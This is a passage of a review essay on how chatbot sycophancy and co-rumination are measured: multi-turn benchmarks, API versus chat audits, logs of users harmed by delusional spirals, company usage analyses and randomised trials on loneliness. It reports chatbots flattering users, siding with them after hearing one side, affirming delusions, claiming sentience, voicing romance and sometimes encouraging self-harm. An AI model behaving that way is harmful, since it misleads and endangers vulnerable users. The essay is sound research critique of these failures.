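| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 5% |

These percentages don't show how often models fail in daily life, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed if it failed only one. About two thirds of the sycophancy failures were mild, such as a single clause of undeserved praise. When the researchers ran the same scenarios three times with three of the models, only about half to three fifths of the sycophancy scenarios got the same verdict each time, although the overall rates changed by only a few percentage points.

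For each failed conversation, the researchers located the sentence that the grader had quoted as the clearest example of sycophancy. Only 6 percent of these sentences were in the first reply. The share rose with each turn, reaching 31 percent in the fifth, compared with 20 percent per turn if they were evenly spread. This looks more like drift than SPINE's totals do. But the simulated user's plan adds pressure as the conversation proceeds, and a model can't give in to pressure that hasn't yet been applied. The test therefore shows that sycophancy becomes more visible over five turns of mounting pressure, but not that the model would answer the *same* message more agreeably at the end.

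Conversations about family, friends and social life produced the most sycophancy, at 57 percent on average, and those about science and technology the least, at 30 percent. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that the model can rely on facts when answering a technical question, while a quarrel is mostly about feelings and loyalties. If so, tests that use factual errors will tend to underestimate how readily chatbots take Mia's side.

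The separate scores also support the idea that a chatbot can comfort people without agreeing with them. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27 to 3 percent but raised its coldness failures from 1 to 16 percent. With an instruction to be both accurate and warm, sycophancy failures were 8 percent and coldness failures were 0 percent. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

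More turns do not always bring more agreement. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Spreading pressure over several turns made their reasoning more sycophantic on one set of questions and less sycophantic on the others. The effect also varied widely between models. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the odds of sycophancy were about 41 times higher when the pressure came in a single turn.

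### The chat window and the programming interface

Almost all these tests reach a model through its API, the programming interface for developers, while most people type into a chat window. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They took 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience, and had the model Kimi K2 continue each conversation as the user for 20 turns. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 this way through both the API and the ChatGPT window, for a total of 56 conversations. For the window, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

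Two assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour on average as in the chat window, and suggested outside help about one fortieth as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. Because the two models differed in opposite directions, no simple correction can turn an API result into an estimate of what users see.

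In the chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn, more often than it pushed back.

In the window, both models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around turn 4 and then less and less, while GPT-5 started low and increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is clearly safer if a user's beliefs are getting more extreme, but a tester who compared only whole-conversation averages would have rated the two models equal. The curves are rough, though, because each rests on 14 conversations and the two assistants' grades for individual turns correlated at only 0.41.

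The audit also shows how quickly such results go out of date. The project whose opening messages the researchers borrowed had tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025 and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When the researchers repeated the test in October under the same model name, the ratio had roughly reversed.

The simulated user could also be unrealistic. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing from the ambulance and the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with this. The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary mode, which has no memory of earlier chats, so the audit didn't test what happens when someone returns to the same belief every evening.

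### Simulated crises from 18 reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to serious harm. The cases involved addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, with three cases of each. GPT-5 rewrote every case for users of different ages, genders and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. It then wrote the user's messages for each scenario, following clinical descriptions of how the condition worsens in stages.

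Four models replied to these messages, for a total of 157,054 turns. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classified each reply by whether it would improve the user's situation, worsen it or make no difference. Excluding the opening messages, 53 percent of replies were classified as ones that would improve the situation and 37 percent as ones that would worsen it.

Most of the models did better as the crisis deepened, probably because later messages stated the danger more openly. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76 percent in the first stage to 93 percent in the fourth, and Gemma 3's rose from 44 to 68 percent. Llama 4 Maverick improved less, from 36 to 49 percent. Euryale, a model popular for role-play, stayed at about 26 percent. A teenager brooding over a curt message would be at the first stage at most, where the models did relatively badly.

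The researchers also report that three of the models deteriorated sharply in the fifth and most extreme stage. But only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and homicide was among the hardest topics throughout. Gemma 3's 51 percent in that stage is below its 68 percent in the fourth but above its 38 percent average for homicide. For this model at least, the apparent decline probably reflects the change of topic.

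This design cannot reveal a feedback loop, because GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the replies could not affect what the user said next. The grader was given a summary of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could miss replies that were harmless individually but harmful when repeated. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it was answering messages it had written itself and a related model judged the replies.

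The rating "worsens" is a model's assessment of a piece of text. Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, regards the work as a first step while better data and high-quality studies of people are lacking. The work is most useful for finding situations in which chatbots respond badly, but it provides little evidence of how often people get into them.

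### Length and stored personal detail

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) came close to a proper test of drift by asking models the same questions with and without a long, real conversation beforehand. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

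The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts of the kind that Cheng and colleagues used, whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. With no earlier conversation, the models failed to suggest any wrongdoing in between 30 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 73 percent (GPT 4.1 Mini) of their answers. The researchers repeated the dilemmas after three kinds of added material:

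- **Filler:** unrelated, computer-generated conversations as long as the student's own.
- **History:** the student's actual two weeks of conversation.
- **Profile:** a short summary of the student, of the kind that a chatbot's memory feature might store.

Filler shows the effect of length alone, so any further rise with the real history suggests that its content also has an effect. The table gives the estimated percentage-point increase in sycophantic answers for the three models that became more agreeable after filler.

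| Model | Filler | History | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15 | 25 | no significant change |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 Mini, a real history had about the same effect as filler of equal length, so length may account for most of the small rise. Length can't explain the profile's much larger effect, because a profile is far shorter than the history it summarises. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same pattern, rising 2 points after the history and 33 after the profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either, which suggests that a chatbot can have information about its user without becoming more agreeable.

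Unlike the history, the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Researchers could test this by giving the models the profile without the instruction, or the instruction with someone else's profile. They would also have to repeat the test on commercial memory features, which may store and use personal details differently.

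In the MIT EECS news release *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says the filler result suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found that long, generic text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the effect of length may well depend on both. Their results are closer on personal detail, which raised agreement in most of the models Jain's team tested.

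Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* claims more than the evidence supports. The study compared answers with and without two weeks of prior conversation. It did not measure whether a model agreed more on day ten than on day three, so it can't show that agreement rises steadily. The students had also used the chatbot for many things, including coursework, data analysis and recipes. Two weeks spent going over a quarrel might have a stronger or different effect.

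### Tests of dwelling

Most of the tests so far measure whether a model gives up a correct or fair position. A chatbot could pass them all and still keep Mia brooding until midnight by telling her, accurately, that she can't know what Hannah meant, and then listing the possibilities again.

*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) came closer to testing this. A language model played patients in conversations with three small, openly available mental-health chatbots, while a search program looked for ways of talking that led to failures. It found 67 distinct routes to failure. The most common type, with 19 routes, was the "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps affirming hopeless thoughts without offering another way of seeing them or a way to cope. In one such conversation, the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot's twelfth reply says that the exhaustion "is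 valid".

This is much like co-brooding. Three mental-health practitioners read a sample of the transcripts and found the spirals concerning, and one compared such talk to "practicing hopelessness". The patients' growing despair is not evidence that affirmation causes despair, because the search program could make a patient express more distress at any turn and was rewarded for finding failures. The program also counted routes but did not measure how often an ordinary conversation would take one.

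Other simulations cover related patterns. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), simulated patients repeatedly ask for the same reassurance in different words, which is closer to reassurance seeking than to co-rumination. In *CoMPASS* (2026), simulated users talk with eight frontier models over 12 turns, expressing slightly more attachment to the chatbot each time it accepts their previous expression of it. Because these users are instructed to escalate, the test can show whether a chatbot goes along with growing attachment but not whether it creates any.

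*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that as a simulated user's messages became more distressed, the model's replies moved from practical help towards praise and encouragement. A count of flips would miss this change. In one example, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend is pregnant got mostly guidance in the first two turns. By the time he wrote that he had no idea what to buy or where to find a parenting course, the replies were mainly praise, although he had asked for a plan. No single reply was wrong, and he may have needed the encouragement.

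A closer test of co-rumination would use a simulated Mia whose account of the quarrel is true, so the chatbot has no error to correct. She would return to the same message several times, and the grader would count how often the chatbot speculated about Hannah's motives, asked for more of the story or suggested something to do about it. Sending one of Mia's messages word for word both early and late in the conversation would then show whether the chatbot itself had become more likely to dwell on the quarrel.

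## Records of real conversations with chatbots

Saved chat logs show what real people typed, sometimes over years, but no researcher controlled what either side wrote. The available logs come from two very different groups: a few people who reported serious harm and handed over their chat histories, and hundreds of thousands of ordinary users whose conversations a company sampled and analysed automatically.

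### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can't show how often harm involves delusion. Two users supplied almost half of the messages, so the rates below are averages across users.

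The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or labels for kinds of message, which they later reduced to 28. Examples are "the assistant offers positive affirmation" and "the user expresses social isolation". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest.

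To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, and the model's agreement with their majority view was 0.57. The model missed few matches but flagged too many messages. People confirmed only 183 of the 299 it flagged.

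More than 70 percent of chatbot messages had at least one sign of sycophancy according to the paper's results, but more than 80 percent did according to its introduction. The check's results differed greatly among the three most common signs.

| Code | Share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
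| Reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |

A chatbot ascribes grand significance when it tells users that they or their ideas have historic or cosmic importance. A reflective summary restates what the user just wrote. If only a third of the flagged messages in these two categories were flagged correctly, the true share for each is closer to 12 percent, though the samples are too small to settle the figure. The researchers also think the human raters were wrong in some of the disputed cases.

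The 70 percent figure also covers more than undue agreement. The affirmation code includes emotional reassurance without any praise, so a chatbot telling Mia that it hurts when a friend goes cold would count. The figure also includes reflective summaries, which any attentive friend might offer. The researchers did not apply their codes to the logs of unharmed users, so we can't tell whether 70 percent is unusual.

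Among messages whose model was identified in the logs, 81 percent came from conversations with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals.

### Why long conversations are hard to interpret

The researchers also tested which codes went with longer conversations. For each code, they fitted an equation to the messages:

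log(messages remaining) = constant + *b* × code present + *d* × fraction of conversation completed + error

The number *b* measures how much more conversation followed messages with the code than messages without it at the same relative position. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also continued longer after the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, ascribed grand significance, or misstated what it could do.

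The equation can't show which came first, so it doesn't establish that such messages keep people talking. Once relative position is held constant, "messages remaining" is almost the same measure as total length. For example, a message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it, while one halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20. The result therefore shows little more than that these codes are more common in long conversations.

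A declaration of love may well keep a user typing. But a long conversation may also change how the chatbot behaves, and the researchers suggest that its safeguards may weaken. Or a lonely user may want a romance, ask for one and stay for hours, in which case the user's wishes explain both the romance and the length.

Lasting differences between users could produce the same result, as they could in the follow-up studies of pupils. Among users with at least 50 conversations, typical conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages. The researchers accounted for these differences in their margins of error but not in the estimate itself.

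Another figure has a similar problem. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. The baseline includes all the conversations, even those about physics or career advice, so part of the difference arises because romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations.

Of the 14 users with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history, which counts against a simple pattern of each conversation running longer than the last. Their total use could still have grown, because people can start many short conversations instead of continuing a long one.

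### What keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* makes better use of the order of messages in the same 19 users' logs. Its model estimates how strongly a delusional message from the user or the chatbot predicts later ones from each of them, and how quickly that influence fades.

A delusional message from the user strongly predicted one from the chatbot, but this influence halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user started much weaker but faded more slowly, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself lasted longest, taking 2.5 turns to halve. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while each of the other influences multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.5.

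This mechanism differs from the loop in the worked example, where the chatbot's affirmation depended only on the user's current distress. If quarrels work the same way, a chatbot that called Hannah hostile in turn 3 may still do so in turn 20, even though Mia has begun to doubt it. A tester who measured only how the chatbot responds to Mia's latest message would miss this.

These estimates don't establish cause. If a user and a chatbot spend fifty turns on a theory of time travel, the chatbot's messages will resemble each other because the topic stays the same. The labeling may also make the messages look more alike, because the model that assigned the labels was given each message together with the three before it. The researchers considered an experiment unethical because it would mean encouraging delusions in real people.

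### What earlier disclosure does to later replies

Experiments with simulated users avoid that ethical problem and can separate influences that occur together in real logs, where people usually reveal more, change topic and become more upset as a conversation lengthens. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a simulated user had revealed earlier, then compared models' replies to messages of the same depth, which ranged from small talk to emotional vulnerability. The simulated users discussed six kinds of topic, including friendship, and had seven kinds of vulnerability, such as fear of abandonment. Each of the four models had 126 conversations for each pattern of disclosure.

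The models replied differently depending on what had come before, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's framing. The total amount of deep disclosure mattered more than its order or any single vulnerable moment. Most of the differences shrank but remained detectable after the user returned to shallow talk for several turns. This is close to the test needed to show drift, and it fits the finding by Jain's team that personal content can matter independently of length. But history can change how a model treats the user's framing without always making the model more agreeable.

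Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with the human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when the user stepped back from disclosure. This matters for co-rumination because a friend can then let the subject drop, as Priya can when Mia stops talking about Hannah and mentions her homework.

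### Conversations of ordinary users

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers a more typical group. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took a random sample of about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. It removed requests to write content and kept 131,484 conversations in which people sought support such as counselling, coaching, personal advice or companionship. These made up 2.9 percent of the sample, in line with the low rates earlier research found for ChatGPT.

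To see whether people's mood worsened as they talked, Anthropic compared the tone of each user's first three and last three messages in conversations with at least six user messages. A language model rated tone on a five-step scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, people ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) adds that no change was the most common result and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

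This is evidence against the idea that emotional conversations with a chatbot usually make people feel worse as they go on, but it is weaker evidence about co-rumination. As Anthropic notes, people tend to present a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral language later, which would raise the score even if they felt no better. The model was also instructed to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion expressed, so a calm message about a terrible fear would not count as negative. And because the analysis can't track people from day to day, it would miss relief that turns into harm later.

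Anthropic also found that Claude resisted or challenged something the user said in fewer than 10 percent of the supportive conversations. Many users may have said nothing that called for a challenge, so the low rate does not necessarily mean that Claude was sycophantic.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, which left about 639,000, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude spoke frankly, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. In one common failure, Claude agreed that the other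 person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, as the chatbot did with Mia.

The 9 percent is not comparable with the 70 percent in the harmed users' logs. Anthropic's grader checked whole conversations for failures, while the other study counted affirming messages whether or not the affirmation was deserved. The models and topics also differed.

Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude (18 percent) as when they did not (9 percent). Pressure from users may therefore lead chatbots to agree, as it did in the scripted tests. But people pushed back more often in conversations about relationships (21 percent, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere), where sycophancy was also more common. The topic could therefore explain part of the difference.

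In all these analyses, a company examined its own product. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each choose their own questions and analyse roughly 250,000 conversations. Such access could let psychologists look for co-rumination directly.

### Which parts of co-rumination appear

None of these projects set out to measure co-rumination, and their categories capture little of it.

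| Feature of co-rumination | Nearest measure in the logs |
|---|---|
| Rehashing the same problem | None; a reflective summary is a single restatement |
| Speculating about causes and consequences | Delusion codes, which cover only impossible or highly implausible ideas |
| Dwelling on bad feelings | Codes for feelings behind self-harm or violence; overall tone |
| Encouraging the other to go on | None; the researchers measured how long conversations lasted but not what invited the next message |

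Mia's guess that Hannah will turn the group against her is plausible, so the codes for delusion would not cover it. They also would not cover a chatbot helping her make the same guess ten times. The harmed users' logs do include invitations to continue. In one of the paper's examples, the chatbot calls an idea a huge potential angle and asks whether to explore it "more deeply". But the code book has no category for follow-up questions, which helped keep problem talk going in Rose's recordings of friends.

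The codes for crises come closest to measuring whether the chatbot dwells on feelings. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. The chatbot acknowledged the feelings in 66 percent of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. These figures don't show whether the chatbot dwelt on the feelings after acknowledging them.

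All 19 users in the logs expressed friendship towards the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest in at least five messages. Gloom appears much less often, although the codes barely cover it. Users said they felt alone or cut off in only 1.6 percent of their messages, but they endorsed a delusion in 15.5 percent, often that they had made a great discovery. These conversations look more like shared delusion than co-rumination.

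Interviews provide some of the detail that the codes leave out. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Some described going back to the same relationship conflict. One felt the chatbot enabled "overthinking and just dissecting every little situation" when she could have moved on sooner. Another said its continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist afterwards resolved the matter. But a participant who could no longer afford therapy valued the chatbot because it helped him "dissect" his thoughts.

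### Who is missing from the records

People who volunteer their logs because a chatbot harmed them can show what a bad case looks like, but not how common such cases are. Searches for accounts of harm have the same limitation. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so teenagers who used the service without trouble were unlikely to appear.

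The 19 logs also leave out harm without delusion, which seems to be common among people who report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users and people close to them, and 102 involved delusions. Someone who became sadder and slept badly after months of going over a quarrel, but had no delusions, would belong with the other 83.

A platform's averages, by contrast, can hide rare declines. Suppose that 200 conversations in 100,000 end one point lower on Anthropic's scale of tone and all the others end 0.05 higher. The average change is then 0.048, compared with 0.05 if every conversation had improved by that amount, so the average doesn't reveal the 200. Satisfaction ratings may not reveal such cases either. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, in which the few users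 whose ability to make decisions suffered had at first rated those conversations positively.

Psychologists have mostly studied co-rumination in adolescents, who are almost absent from both kinds of log. Claude is open only to adults, and the four harmed users who gave their details were all at least 30. The company's data also lack repeated visits. Its 2025 sample contained no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category, and its 2026 sample kept only one per user. In either sample, someone who kept returning to the same quarrel would look much the same as someone who mentioned it once.

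## Trials and surveys that follow chatbot users over time

Trials and surveys that follow users over time can show how someone is doing a month after a chat, which chat logs cannot. Randomised trials also address how the same person would have done with a less agreeable chatbot. Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can run for longer, but their participants choose their own chatbot and how much they use it.

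### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which voters had blamed the person who posted. Each participant then read a reply that sided with the poster or with the voters. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

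After these live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to repair the quarrel by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. In participants' messages to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 percent after an agreeable one.

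If Mia becomes less willing to apologise, her quarrel with Hannah may last longer and give her more to be upset about. Hankin and his co-authors found a similar route, through real quarrels, among adolescents. But the experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether participants later made peace.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. These experiments used a critical chatbot rather than a neutral one, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups could mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict.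 Among 1,099 people, the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame towards the other person or reduce perspective-taking. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more, but it does suggest that much of the earlier effect may have come from the critical chatbot.

In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. A warmer, chattier style also made no difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

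### Why people choose the agreeable chatbot

Participants in Cheng's live chats trusted the agreeable version 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Ibrahim's team investigated the reasons in five studies with 3,075 people.

First, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. They wanted more understanding and care (*d* = 0.77, where *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64) from the person, but about as much practical advice from either. Another 391 people then discussed a real problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one scored no higher on practical advice, but it scored higher on understanding and care (0.54) and on recognition (0.73), the two kinds of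 support the first group had wanted more from someone close to them.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in before they talked to a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version expected that making that person understand them would take slightly more effort (0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). This second result is the opposite of what the co-rumination account predicts, at least for that evening, because talking about a problem should make people want to talk about it more. Feeling that she has talked enough could still be bad for Mia if she then doesn't mention Hannah to Priya, who might see the quarrel differently.

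In a separate study, 500 people had very short conversations, of three turns each, with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

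### Three weeks with the same chatbot

The longest of the five studies randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, of 7 to 20 turns each. They picked their topics from a list of 16 that the researchers designed around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Because that model tends to agree with users by default, the neutral version used a second step to remove any leftover praise or validation.

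People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one. The increases were small, but no other measure taken after each conversation rose. People also felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others, though this advantage did not grow.

The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so in week three the model had no information about what the user had typed in week one. They also kept its instructions the same throughout. The growth in participants' sense of being understood therefore can't come from the model gradually adapting to them. The trial tests accumulated exposure, not drift across conversations. It does not fully exclude a feedback loop, because participants may have learnt to write in ways that drew warmer replies.

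Other effects did not clearly build up. Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic-chatbot group than in the neutral-chatbot group (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted, which looks more like a quick shift than a slow buildup.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56 percent of the time. The two groups spent the same amount of time with other people.

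Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing their friends with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Friends did not seem significantly less understanding than before, so they may have become less satisfying because the chatbot nearly matched them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers controlled only which chatbot people used, not the size of the gap. A bad week with friends could reduce both the gap and the satisfaction.

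The satisfaction result also needs replication because the researchers registered it as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, the sycophantic chatbot significantly changed only whether people preferred advice from humans or AI. It did not significantly affect how understood people felt by others, how humble they were about their own opinions, or how favourably they compared themselves with others. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no comparison group without a chatbot for the weekly questions about social satisfaction.

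Co-rumination predicts that both felt closeness and distress rise. The trial supports the first prediction but not the second, since emotional well-being was about the same with all three chatbots. However, the trial changed how much the chatbots agreed with participants, not how much participants dwelt on a problem. Participants chose from a list of varied topics, whereas Mia returns to one message from Hannah night after night.

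### A month of daily conversations

Other long trials varied how people used a chatbot but not how much it agreed with them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the four outcomes the researchers registered in advance: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

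The first version of the paper reported several small differences between the groups, such as people assigned to personal topics ending slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The early analysis controlled for the time people spent with the chatbot, but the assignment affected that time. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Someone who used the chatbot for five minutes a day was a fairly heavy user in the text group but a light user in the voice group, so the analysis was comparing different kinds of people.

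The remaining finding is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so growing loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether daily use was better or worse than none.

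The personal topics were also very different from co-rumination. One prompt asked the chatbot to help users reflect on what they were most grateful for. Still, a month of these conversations seems to have changed whom people wanted to talk to about their problems. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the trial, reports that among people assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent, while the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither changed much among people assigned to non-personal topics. Only the text version was standard ChatGPT; the two voice versions had instructions to be more professional or more emotionally engaging. But people assigned to non-personal topics used the same three versions, so the shift seems to depend on talking about personal matters.

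Such changes may not last. In 2024, another team asked 89 adults to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, in scenarios such as managing stress and talking through personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of these people a year later and found no significant difference between the two groups in loneliness, dependence or problematic use after correcting for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, the first group was lonelier. A sample this small could easily miss a modest lasting effect.

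The same survey found that people who had used AI for company or escape reported more problematic use a year later. This seemed to depend more on whether they used AI to manage their feelings than on how often they used it. Part of the link may come from the questionnaire, because its scale of problematic use includes turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Problematic use was also rare, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the scale's midpoint.

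### Trials that reduced loneliness

Some short trials found that chatbots helped. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked with a companion chatbot every day for a week and were less lonely after each session. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. But loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The analysis left out people who missed a day, and they may have found the chatbot less helpful.

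The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another controlled trial, in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games used for comparison had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, though some participants had dropped out by then. The 14-day group also met more people in person.

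Chatbots don't seem to have made these participants lonely by acting as poor substitutes for friends, since 84 percent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot can therefore increase loneliness by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other, even without flattery or brooding. Researchers who find that heavy chatbot users are lonely need to rule out this explanation before they blame sycophancy.

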